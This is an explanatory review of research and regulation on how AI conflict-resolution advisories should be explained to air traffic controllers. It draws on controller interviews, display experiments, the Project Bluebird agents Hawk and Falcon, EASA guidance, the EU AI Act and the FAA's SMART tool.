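Experimenters choose in advance which explanations to compare, so they may never test the one controllers would have asked for. Researchers who interviewed controllers or watched them work found some needs that the experiments had not covered, such as help writing a report after an incident.

### Eleven reasons to want an explanation

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues questioned whether controllers (ATCOs, or air traffic control officers) need explanations at all, which most earlier projects had assumed. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. Three were also instructors. Only three had ratings for area control, which includes en-route work, and the other five worked in and around airports.

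Each video session lasted between 2 and 3.5 hours. Controllers first talked about the explanations they had received in training. They then imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had found a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. The researchers presented, in random order, eleven purposes an explanation might serve. For each, they asked controllers whether they would accept the advice, whether they would need an explanation, and what it should contain. Finally, the controllers ranked the purposes by importance.

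| Purpose or situation | Controllers who needed an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Telling a supervisor why an action was the safest | 7 |
| Learning from the system's advice | 6 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts received different advice | 6 |
| Settling a disagreement with the system | 4 |
| Making a small improvement to the advice | 4 |
| Weighing the effects on another sector | 4 |
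| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| The advice matches the controller's own assessment | None, but 1 on request |

Controllers also strongly wanted reasons when they doubted that an advisory was safe, or when the system seemed to favour one aircraft over another that was equally urgent. But most said they would reject the advice in those situations. They wanted the explanation mainly to find out whether the system had a fault and where else the fault might appear.

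Controllers most often wanted explanations for the two tasks they ranked as least important. Reports and briefings for supervisors had median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5 out of 11, while checking safety had a median of 1.5. The rankings did not differ significantly overall, which is unsurprising with eight people, but in their comments the controllers also described reports as administration that does not affect live traffic. The number of controllers who want an explanation for a task is therefore a poor guide to how much the explanation would improve safety.

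For reports, the controllers wanted help explaining their own reasons as well as the system's. Two insisted on keeping their own point of view in the text. Two also thought the system could write the report "in a way that protects me". A report written to protect the controller might have low fidelity, since the most accurate account of an advisory could be the one that makes the controller's decision look worst.

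Five of the eight controllers thought an explanation unnecessary when they did not yet trust the system. One pointed out that a distrustful controller would probably doubt the explanation too. This fits what Valle and colleagues concluded from the TAPAS trials, that users gain trust mainly by watching a system perform well. Controllers differed more on whether they needed an explanation when they disagreed with the advice. One reported mostly needing no explanation after rejecting an advisory, while another said an explanation could completely change the decision.

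All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven wanted no explanation for it. Skipping the explanation saves time but could leave them unaware of an error they shared with the system.

For live work, controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic on the radar, and short messages giving callsigns and headings. They wanted to be able to turn explanations off. For use afterwards, they asked for more detailed explanations, with pictures of the traffic at particular moments.

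These answers are about an imagined system, and the way the researchers described some purposes may have encouraged controllers to say yes. For instance, it would be odd for a controller to say they wanted to learn from the advice but didn't need the reasons for it. Fennedy and colleagues accept that the research was subjective and call for objective measures. They also see potential in conversational explanations, partly because six of the controllers had used tools such as ChatGPT. But the controllers had used these tools for tasks such as proofreading emails and planning trips, which is little evidence that they would want a conversation during live traffic.

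### One second to understand the advice

*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reports what nine experts said about ARTIMATION's three displays: the bare solution, the heat map and the storyboard. The experts had more than ten years' experience and took part in Toulouse in July 2022. The paper's methods section describes 16 people aged 21 to 29, who cannot be the same group. The experts' average ratings for understanding are identical to the twelve averages in the project's later paper, so the later figures evidently cover the nine experts and exclude the students.

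Eight of the nine preferred the bare solution, mainly because it let them decide faster. One said that a controller has "one second" to understand what a tool proposes. They also disliked that the heat map covered the aircraft's routes and had red areas, because controllers associate red with a need for immediate action. Some of these complaints are about how the heat map was drawn rather than the information it showed, so a different design might have done better.

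The questionnaires were less one-sided than the interviews.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| Felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Tool improved awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The differences are too small to support Hurter and colleagues' conclusion that more explanation increases trust and situation awareness. With nine experts, an average rises by 0.11 if one person gives one point more. The heat map's lead in confidence is therefore three points in total across the nine experts, and the storyboard's lead in awareness is two. The bare solution led in liking by much more, ten points over the heat map and 14 over the storyboard.

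The interviews also gave a reason to be cautious about unfamiliar advice, even when it is well explained. One expert was reluctant to use a solution that was not his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong. A controller who has made a plan knows what should happen next and has probably thought about what to do if it doesn't, while one who accepts a turn the system advises may know neither. The system would have to show the rest of its plan, such as when the aircraft should turn back. Explaining how the algorithm found the turn would not help with this.

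*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) reports a similar preference in a survey about drone traffic. Zou and Borst designed 20 items of information for people who would supervise an automated traffic system near airports, and asked controllers and drone experts which they needed. They distinguished operational transparency, roughly information about the traffic and the system's intentions, from engineering transparency, which concerns how the algorithm works. Participants generally preferred operational transparency in normal conditions, and thought transparency was most necessary when the automation failed.

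### How controllers judge colleagues and tools

Controllers already rely on colleagues and tools whose reasoning they cannot fully see. To find out how, Procter and Rouncefield (2025, *Trustworthy AI*) observed work in two British operations rooms and in simulator training. They also talked to 12 controllers for about an hour each and to instructors at a training college. They used ethnography, which means studying people in their normal surroundings to find out what they do as well as what they say they do.

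British controllers work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts and so come to know one another's habits. A follow-up paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), describes how this familiarity changes the way they work. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, controllers leave more unsaid and use more shortcuts, which can get aircraft through a sector faster and with less fuel. With a newly qualified colleague, they make their intentions more explicit and work more cautiously. They still trust the new colleague to a basic standard because they trust the training and examinations he or she has passed.

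Controllers adjust their trust in tools in a similar way. One told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts flagged by a tool "were never conflicts", so controllers had to get good at spotting the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90 per cent of the time but had been "caught out" in certain situations, and watched those more closely. The researchers removed the tools' names from the quotations, so the two controllers may have had different tools in mind, and both figures are impressions. But both controllers knew that errors were more likely in some situations than in others, a pattern Procter and Rouncefield call a tool's "trust contours".

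Controllers learn where a tool is reliable from their own mistakes and from colleagues' tips. When in doubt, they compare one tool with another, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone. In Procter's article *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (Stuff, 2026), a controller recalls that everyone was nervous when conflict alerts first arrived. They became confident once they had learned the few situations in which the alerts were wrong.

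This suggests a kind of explanation that the experiments did not test. Controllers could learn during training where a system's advice tends to be poor, for example with slow-climbing aircraft or in strong winds, and then receive little or no explanation of each advisory. Procter and Rouncefield argue that AI tools can be useful without being perfectly reliable, provided controllers can recognise when to be careful.

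That condition may be hard to meet with a neural network. Controllers can learn a tool's weak points only if its errors follow a pattern they can recognise, and a network's errors may depend on combinations of inputs that look ordinary on the radar. Retraining could also change when the network makes errors, so a controller's experience with the old version could be misleading. Procter and Rouncefield watched controllers use existing tools, so they could not observe either problem.

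### Thinking aloud about Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built agents that control simulated traffic. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon. The display marked relevant aircraft with coloured circles, listed each agent's recent instructions and drew Falcon's plans as lines. The researchers had chosen to show relevant aircraft and plans after discussions with controllers.

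Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its designers based on expert interviews and training materials. Some rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising levels. When a controller selects an aircraft, Hawk treats as relevant every other aircraft that risks losing separation with it. Hawk decides only the next instruction, so it has no longer-term plan to display. Controllers had to work out from the list of past instructions whether it was behaving as if it had one.

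Falcon plans each aircraft's whole route through the sector as a series of points and levels. It adjusts these repeatedly in search of a safe and efficient solution that gets each aircraft to its agreed exit. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon works in four steps:

1. It looks for the most efficient plan for the new aircraft.
2. It identifies the other aircraft relevant to that plan.
3. It adds any aircraft relevant to those aircraft.
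4. It optimises the plans of the whole group together.

The third step can put a circle around an aircraft that the selected aircraft will never meet. Suppose aircraft A is in conflict with B, and B cannot move aside without getting in the way of C. Falcon then has to account for C when it plans A's route, even though A and C may stay 50 miles apart.

The circles helped controllers diagnose one of Hawk's mistakes. Hawk had marked two aircraft on the same route as relevant to each other because the one behind was faster. The controllers saw that it was gaining at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate, two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to come within 5 miles of each other, and an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 200 miles in that time. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another.

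The controllers could reach that conclusion because the circle marked the aircraft Hawk was responding to and the radar showed how fast the gap was closing. The display did not show the rule Hawk had applied or the closing speed at which it would have ignored the other aircraft. Controllers did not need either to see that the judgement was poor, though an engineer would need both to correct it.

The display was less helpful when Hawk failed to act. Hawk kept one aircraft on headings when the controllers thought it should have let the pilot return to normal navigation. They called this "over controlling" and could not understand the reason for it. Circles can show why an agent moves an aircraft away from others, but they are less likely to explain why it has not yet let the aircraft return to normal navigation. A plan with a time for the return might have explained the delay, but Hawk does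 not plan that far ahead.

Hawk's circles showed what currently mattered, while Falcon's display also showed the agent's plans for every other aircraft in the group. Controllers saw the benefit of these plans, but one said that "it is a lot to interpret". Because Falcon optimises the plans together, a controller who wonders why aircraft A takes a detour may also have to examine the plans for B and C.

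Falcon's plans may also have been harder to recognise. Carvell and colleagues found that Hawk's solutions looked more like the techniques taught to controllers, because experts had helped to write its rules, while Falcon tended to produce highly optimised routes rather than orderly and repeatable ones. A controller can take in a familiar manoeuvre at a glance but has to work through an unfamiliar one point by point. Falcon's display was also fuller, so the comparison with Hawk does not show whether the display or the unfamiliar plans caused the difficulty.

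Judging whether an agent has marked the right aircraft is also complicated. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which deals with Bluebird's simulator, states that relevance depends on the agent, so developers have to check it for each one, and that experts can assess whether they would have picked the same aircraft. This tests the agent's judgement but not the fidelity of the display. If Falcon's plan for A did depend on C, removing C's circle because experts found it odd would make the display neater but less accurate.

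Procter and colleagues present their findings as preliminary. They do not report how many controllers took part, how often the agents marked the wrong aircraft, or how many of those mistakes the controllers noticed. The sessions show that circles can help experienced controllers find a fault, but not how reliably.

### Safe but not good enough

Seeing more of an agent's reasoning did not always make controllers trust it more. One controller described feeling increasingly negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a safe, transparent agent if its work falls short of their professional standards.

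Instructors had already applied those standards more formally. Carvell and colleagues gave Hawk and Falcon three 30-minute examination exercises from the NATS basic course. Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, but the assessor graded both unsatisfactory for safety. The instructors had noted several cases in which an agent had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart if something unexpected happened, such as a pilot responding slowly.

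| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Between the two rounds, the developers used the instructors' written comments to make Hawk detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

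These grades suggest that a common form of explanation leaves out something important. A message that two aircraft will pass 6 miles apart does not show whether they would stay apart without further instructions, as British trainees learn to ensure. An advisory could include that information.

The standard is not entirely uniform. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors mark each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they marked agents about as consistently as trainees. That agreement is well above chance, but two competent instructors could still disagree about a particular solution. Controllers also told Procter and Rouncefield that different watches use the same equipment in different ways.

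### At work, in training and after an incident

A person's role affects which explanation is useful, largely because it determines how much time they have and what they must decide.

| | Time available | Decision | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller at work | Seconds, sometimes minutes | Whether to act on this advisory | Aircraft involved, expected separation, next steps |
| Trainee | Can often pause the exercise | How to solve similar conflicts | Reasons, alternatives, consequences of mistakes |
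| Instructor | During and after the exercise | Whether the technique is sound | Whole plan, and how it changed |
| Investigator | Probably days or longer | What happened and why | Data, advice and display at each moment |

All the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed said explanations had been very important in their training. Instructors pause a simulator to explain, point at the radar while they talk, and go through recordings afterwards. Some instructors explain with calculations and others from instinct and experience, and trainees differ in which they find easier to follow. Some trainees are afraid of looking foolish if they ask questions. Software might make asking easier, though Fennedy and colleagues did not test that.

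Five of the nine experts in Hurter and colleagues' study also thought AI solutions could help in training, for instance by showing how experts with different aims would solve the same conflict. Two warned against introducing them too early, because trainees might copy the system's strategy before they had developed their own. A good explanation might increase that risk by making the system's strategy look like the only sensible one. Showing several sound solutions with the reasons for each would probably be safer.

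Instructors know the techniques but may find them hard to put into words. One said that explaining controlling to a beginner was like explaining how to walk. When instructors assess an agent, they need to see its planning as well as its results. Bluebird's simulator can turn an agent's plans into flight strips, the records of levels and instructions that instructors already use to follow a trainee's thinking. Kent and colleagues designed Mallard's conflict history so that instructors and controllers can replay it after an exercise.

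None of these researchers reports interviewing accident investigators. The closest evidence comes from the controllers who wanted explanations for reports and radar playback. A controller may want help justifying a decision, while an investigator has to establish what data the system had, what it advised, and what the controller could see at the time. An explanation generated a month later could be wrong if engineers had since retrained the model, so the system would need to save the original data and the model version along with its advice.

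### Responsibility for the traffic

A controller's needs would change again if an agent took over more of the work. Procter and Rouncefield distinguish an agent that recommends actions to a controller from one that controls the sector while a controller supervises. A controller who receives recommendations has to judge each one before acting on it, while a supervisor has to notice the one bad action among many good ones and be ready to take over, which requires an up-to-date picture of the whole sector. British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector, and supervising an agent might not keep their skills as fresh.

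*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with expert controllers about CODA, an assistant that can adjust how much it does to the workload. CODA can only monitor and inform, recommend an action and wait for approval, or act and notify the controller, who can veto the action. The display shows who is responsible for each task and gives brief reasons. The designers limited CODA to supporting tasks and left conflict resolution to the controller, so the workshops offer little guidance on how to explain advice to turn an aircraft.

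The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon were not responsible for the traffic, so they could spend time on a puzzling circle without neglecting another aircraft. The instruction to think aloud also encouraged them to look for reasons. A controller in charge of the sector might ignore the circles for lack of time, or study them more carefully because he or she would be responsible for any mistake. Procter and Rouncefield watched controllers who were responsible for real aircraft, but those controllers had no agent advising them.

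It is also uncertain whether controllers would make better decisions if they got what they asked for. The experts who wanted the bare solution may be right that it saves time, but they cannot tell from comparing displays how many faulty advisories they would accept when using it. Controllers learned which conflict alerts to doubt only after using them on real traffic and sometimes being misled.

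## Rules and tools in operation: what has to be explained today

Before controllers can learn a system's weak points on real traffic, regulators have to decide what it must explain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has answered this in detail, but most of its answer is still guidance and proposals. Of the tools described below, those already in use leave the choice of action to the controller, so they have less to explain.

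### Explanations for engineers and for controllers

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable detail and timing depend on the audience. Engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators need to trace how inputs lead to outputs and find where the model performs badly. EASA calls this development and post-operations explainability. Controllers and pilots need operational explainability, which helps them understand the system's actions and anticipate what it will do next.

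How much EASA expects depends on how much the system does. At Level 1A, the system improves what a person can see or work out. At Level 1B, it helps the person choose, but the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while the person oversees it. An advisory that a controller reads and passes to the pilot by radio is therefore Level 1B. If the system sent the instruction to the aircraft when the controller pressed "accept", it would probably count as Level 2.

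EASA applies its principles for operational explainability from Level 1B upward and relies on existing interface design guidelines for Level 1A. Controllers could therefore be given a neural network that only predicts conflicts without the explanations expected of one that proposes a turn, even though a wrong prediction can also mislead them.

EASA wants developers to document how they will explain the model or its individual outputs to engineers and certifiers. It offers heat maps, local approximations and other examples as illustrations, mostly from image recognition. The system should also give a level of confidence in each output and check that its inputs stay within the limits for which the developer has established its performance.

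EASA wants that check to cover the distribution of inputs as well as their range. Suppose a model's training data include aircraft flying at 250 knots and aircraft at flight level 400, but none flying at that speed and that level together. An aircraft doing both would pass a check on each number separately, but a check on the combination could warn the controller to treat the advice with suspicion.

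Confidence figures are easy to misread. If a group model gives a confidence of 95 per cent for a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees, that figure estimates how likely controllers are to choose the turn, not how likely the aircraft are to stay 5 miles apart.

EASA also wants the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with its user recorded in enough detail to reconstruct an incident. The record may include the controller's radio calls and images of what the controller did at the workstation. EASA has in mind official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Such a record would be more useful to an investigator than to a controller who wanted a report that would protect them.

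For controllers, EASA divides explainability into five attributes. The right-hand column applies each one to the constructed example of a 10-degree turn.

| Attribute | What the developer should do | For the 10-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Present the explanation clearly and without ambiguity | "A passes behind B" |
| Relevance | Give what the user needs to judge whether the advice is appropriate | A CPA of 9.9 miles, and any aircraft that blocks other turns |
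| Level of abstraction | Suit the detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise | Miles and headings, with no network weights |
| Timeliness | Choose when to show the explanation, given the urgency | A short reason with the advice, and more on request |
| Validity | Support the explanation with measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | A comparison of predicted CPAs with those actually flown |

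These objectives are sensible, but they set no minimum score for fidelity and leave the developer to decide what counts as enough. A predicted CPA of 9.9 miles can also count as valid under the last row but show nothing about which inputs produced the turn. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes a similar gap in engineering, where EASA sets objectives for defining a model's operating limits but regulators give no guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

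### What is binding in Europe

None of these objectives is law. EASA describes Issue 02 as a basis for later rules, though applicants can use it in the meantime to prepare for approval. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a draft successor, Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which can act with a person present only remotely or not at all. Adding reinforcement learning matters for advisories because researchers have used it to build optimised models, and Issue 02 did not cover it. An unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft keeps the split between operational and development explainability.

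EASA has also started to write rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 and gave the industry three months to comment (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The notice proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 and acceptable ways of meeting them. A second proposal, due in 2026, would connect these to the existing rules for each part of aviation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The agency's terms of reference for this work list the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences among those concerned. EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

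The rules already in force set few requirements for explanation. EASA points out in Issue 02 that Regulation 2017/373, which governs European air traffic services, has requirements on controllers' stress and fatigue but none on building human factors into the design of their equipment. A provider that changes its equipment must assess the safety of the change, including its effect on people. Pilots are better protected, because EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to design the flight deck to reduce crew errors and help crews manage those that still occur. EASA could attach requirements on explanation to two newer regulations, 2023/1768 and 2023/1769, which deal with the certification of air traffic equipment and the approval of the organisations that design or produce it.

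### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover their purpose, accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires their design to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to understand their limitations, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, and override them.

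These articles do not apply directly to air traffic control equipment. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes safety components for managing road traffic but not air traffic. Annex I, its list of product laws, includes the main aviation regulation only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft.

The Act affects controllers' equipment through Article 108, which amends that aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include Articles 13 and 14. The amended provisions cover air traffic service providers and their equipment. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to that section of the Act. The phrase "take into account" gives the Commission some discretion over how much of the Act's wording it puts into an aviation rule. A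 system that advises turns to keep aircraft apart would very probably qualify as a safety component, while one that only reduces delays might not.

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted its position on the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package to simplify the Act that also amends the aviation regulation. The final law entered into force on 27 July, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty for a controller's advisory tool to provide explanations would begin when the aviation rules containing that duty take effect, not on either of these dates.

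### The American position

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan of work and has no list of explanation objectives like EASA's. It focuses on how to show that a system is safe, and recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It also separates learned AI, which no longer changes once in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. This distinction matters to controllers because their knowledge of a tool's weak points could go out of date if the tool kept changing.

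EASA and the FAA describe the relationship between people and machines differently. EASA sets objectives for "human-AI teaming", which at its most advanced includes shared goals and communication between people and AI. The FAA warns against treating AI as if it were a person, and wants to keep people's responsibilities separate from a system's technical requirements. It treats explanation as one feature that a tool's designers might need to provide, while EASA says any safety-related AI system should be explainable.

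The FAA also operates the American air traffic system, so when it buys software for its own staff, it sets the requirements, uses the product and oversees its safety. In Europe, by contrast, a provider such as Spain's ENAIRE needs a separate authority to approve a change.

### Tools that leave the choice to the controller

At the Maastricht control centre, which handles upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, controllers can select two aircraft and use a tool called VERA to project their tracks forward. VERA shows how close the aircraft will come and where they will be at that moment. For the crossing pair in the constructed example, it would show a CPA of zero in ten minutes.

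The British tool iFACTS, in use at the Swanwick centre since 2011, does more of the search for conflicts automatically. It lets controllers try out an instruction, but it also plots possible conflicts by how soon they will happen and how close the aircraft will be, and warns controllers when an aircraft deviates from its instructions.

In their published designs, both tools calculate from radar data, flight plans and models of how aircraft fly, without machine learning. Engineers wrote much of iFACTS in SPARK, a programming language that lets them prove mathematically that code is free of certain errors. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large neural network that advises turns.

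A controller can compare the tools' predictions with the radar as the aircraft move. Neither tool has to justify a choice, because the controller chooses which manoeuvre to try.

### SMART in Washington

In September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace Routes and Trajectories (SMART) in a limited form around Washington's three main airports. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict demand for airspace hours, days or weeks ahead. It is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, and the FAA does not present it as a safety improvement.

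SMART advises traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights through the system, while controllers still keep individual aircraft apart. Its task is therefore closer to the flow management that TAPAS studied in Spain than to choosing a turn for two aircraft that would meet in ten minutes. Traffic managers should usually have more time than controllers to read an explanation. The FAA administrator, Bryan Bedford, said at the launch that the agency was already making "subtle trajectory changes" with SMART and sending weather advisories to the command centre.

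FedScoop reports that FAA staff and local managers are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. In the NPR interview *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (KUNR), the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said that the human operator is "the decider" and that the software never makes a decision. Neither account describes what a traffic manager sees beside a recommendation, whether the tool gives reasons or alternatives, or how certain its predictions are.

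The assurance that a person decides concerns authority, but a traffic manager with full authority to refuse a reroute may still have no idea why the software proposed it. EASA warned in its September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. A person reviewing 100 reroutes an hour has 36 seconds for each, so the number of suggestions matters as much as the right to refuse them.

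Buckendorf also said that the tool looks for the "most optimal" path for every flight. For a whole country's traffic, what counts as optimal depends heavily on the weights given to goals such as total delay and fairness between flights. Delaying one flight by 150 minutes instead of 20 flights by 10 minutes each would save 50 minutes in total, but the passengers on that one flight would bear all of the delay. Neither account explains how SMART weighs these two goals.

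Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs". *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford later eased some of Beyer's worries. This is evidence of how the FAA has handled criticism, not of how well the software explains its advice.

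### What a compliant system could leave unanswered

EASA's guidance, if it became binding in its present form, would cover the controller's three questions unevenly.

| Question | What the guidance would secure | What the controller might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which data and constraints did the system use? | A check that inputs are within the model's limits | Whether an agreed descent or a neighbouring sector's requirement is missing |
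| How did the inputs lead to the output? | Detailed methods for engineers and a usable account for controllers | Which aircraft most influenced the model, and what would have changed its advice |
| By whose standard is the advisory best? | A description of what the system is for | Whether it copies this controller, copies a group or maximises a reward |

The input check can find unusual data but may miss incorrect data that look ordinary. If an aircraft is at flight level 350 but the system has it at 330, both values are well within the normal range. A regulator could require the display to show the level the system used, and doing so would not depend on settling any difficult question about neural networks.

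The standard behind the advice seems the easiest thing to leave out. A display that reads "Turn A right 10 degrees, passes behind B at 9.9 miles" is clear, brief and timely, and engineers can check its accuracy, but it does not name the standard.

The guidance can also be read more strictly. Relevance means giving controllers what they need to judge whether advice is appropriate, and it is hard to judge a detour without knowing its purpose. An authority that read the guidance this way could insist on a label naming the system's objective. The current wording allows this reading but does not require it, and one sentence in the final rules could settle the question.

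### Testing or explanation

Some researchers doubt that explanation deserves this much attention when time is short. Cocchioni and colleagues, who presented the guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION to EASA's experts, suggest that in urgent situations it would be enough to tell the controller what separation the advisory is meant to achieve.

Pilots already follow some automated instructions that come without an explanation. When two aircraft are dangerously close, the collision-avoidance system TCAS tells each crew to climb or descend. Crews must normally comply at once, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. Their confidence in the system comes from testing, training and years of use. If they stopped to evaluate the advice, they could lose the time they need to avoid a collision.

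Testing can also measure reliability. If a system handles 3,000 independent test conflicts without a fault, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its fault rate in similar traffic is below about 1 in 1,000. An explanation provides no such figure, and it can lead controllers to refuse good advisories. Suppose one advisory in 1,000 is faulty, and explanations lead controllers to catch 80 per cent of the faulty ones but also to refuse 2 per cent of the good ones. In 1,000 advisories, they would catch 0.8 faults and refuse about 20 good advisories, or about 25 refusals for every fault caught. If only one in 100,000 were faulty, there would be about 2,500 refusals for every fault caught.

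Twenty-five needless refusals seem acceptable if they prevent one loss of separation, since the controller can usually find another safe solution. It is less clear that 2,500 would be acceptable, because each refusal takes attention away from the rest of the sector. The case for explanation therefore weakens as tested reliability improves, provided the traffic resembles the tests. But wrong wind data could make many advisories faulty in a single afternoon, even if average reliability is high over the long run, and controllers would then badly need a way to identify the faulty ones.

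TCAS is also an imperfect precedent, because its rules relieve pilots of the decision, while EASA keeps controllers responsible for their decisions at both Level 1 and Level 2. If controllers have no grounds for refusing advice, they can only accept everything or refuse on instinct, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for either. Cocchioni and colleagues partly agree, since they consider an explanation critical when the controller and the system disagree.

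In its September paper, EASA links how much testing an AI tool needs to how thoroughly people check its output. It suggests that a tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should have to meet a standard that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, an advisory that controllers cannot verify in the time available would need the strongest evidence from testing.

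Existing what-if tools might provide some of that verification. A controller could enter an advised 10-degree turn in a tool with its own path predictions, see a CPA of 4 miles, and refuse the turn without knowing anything about the neural network. This works only if the two systems do not share the error. If both use the same wrong wind data, both may show a CPA of 9.9 miles.
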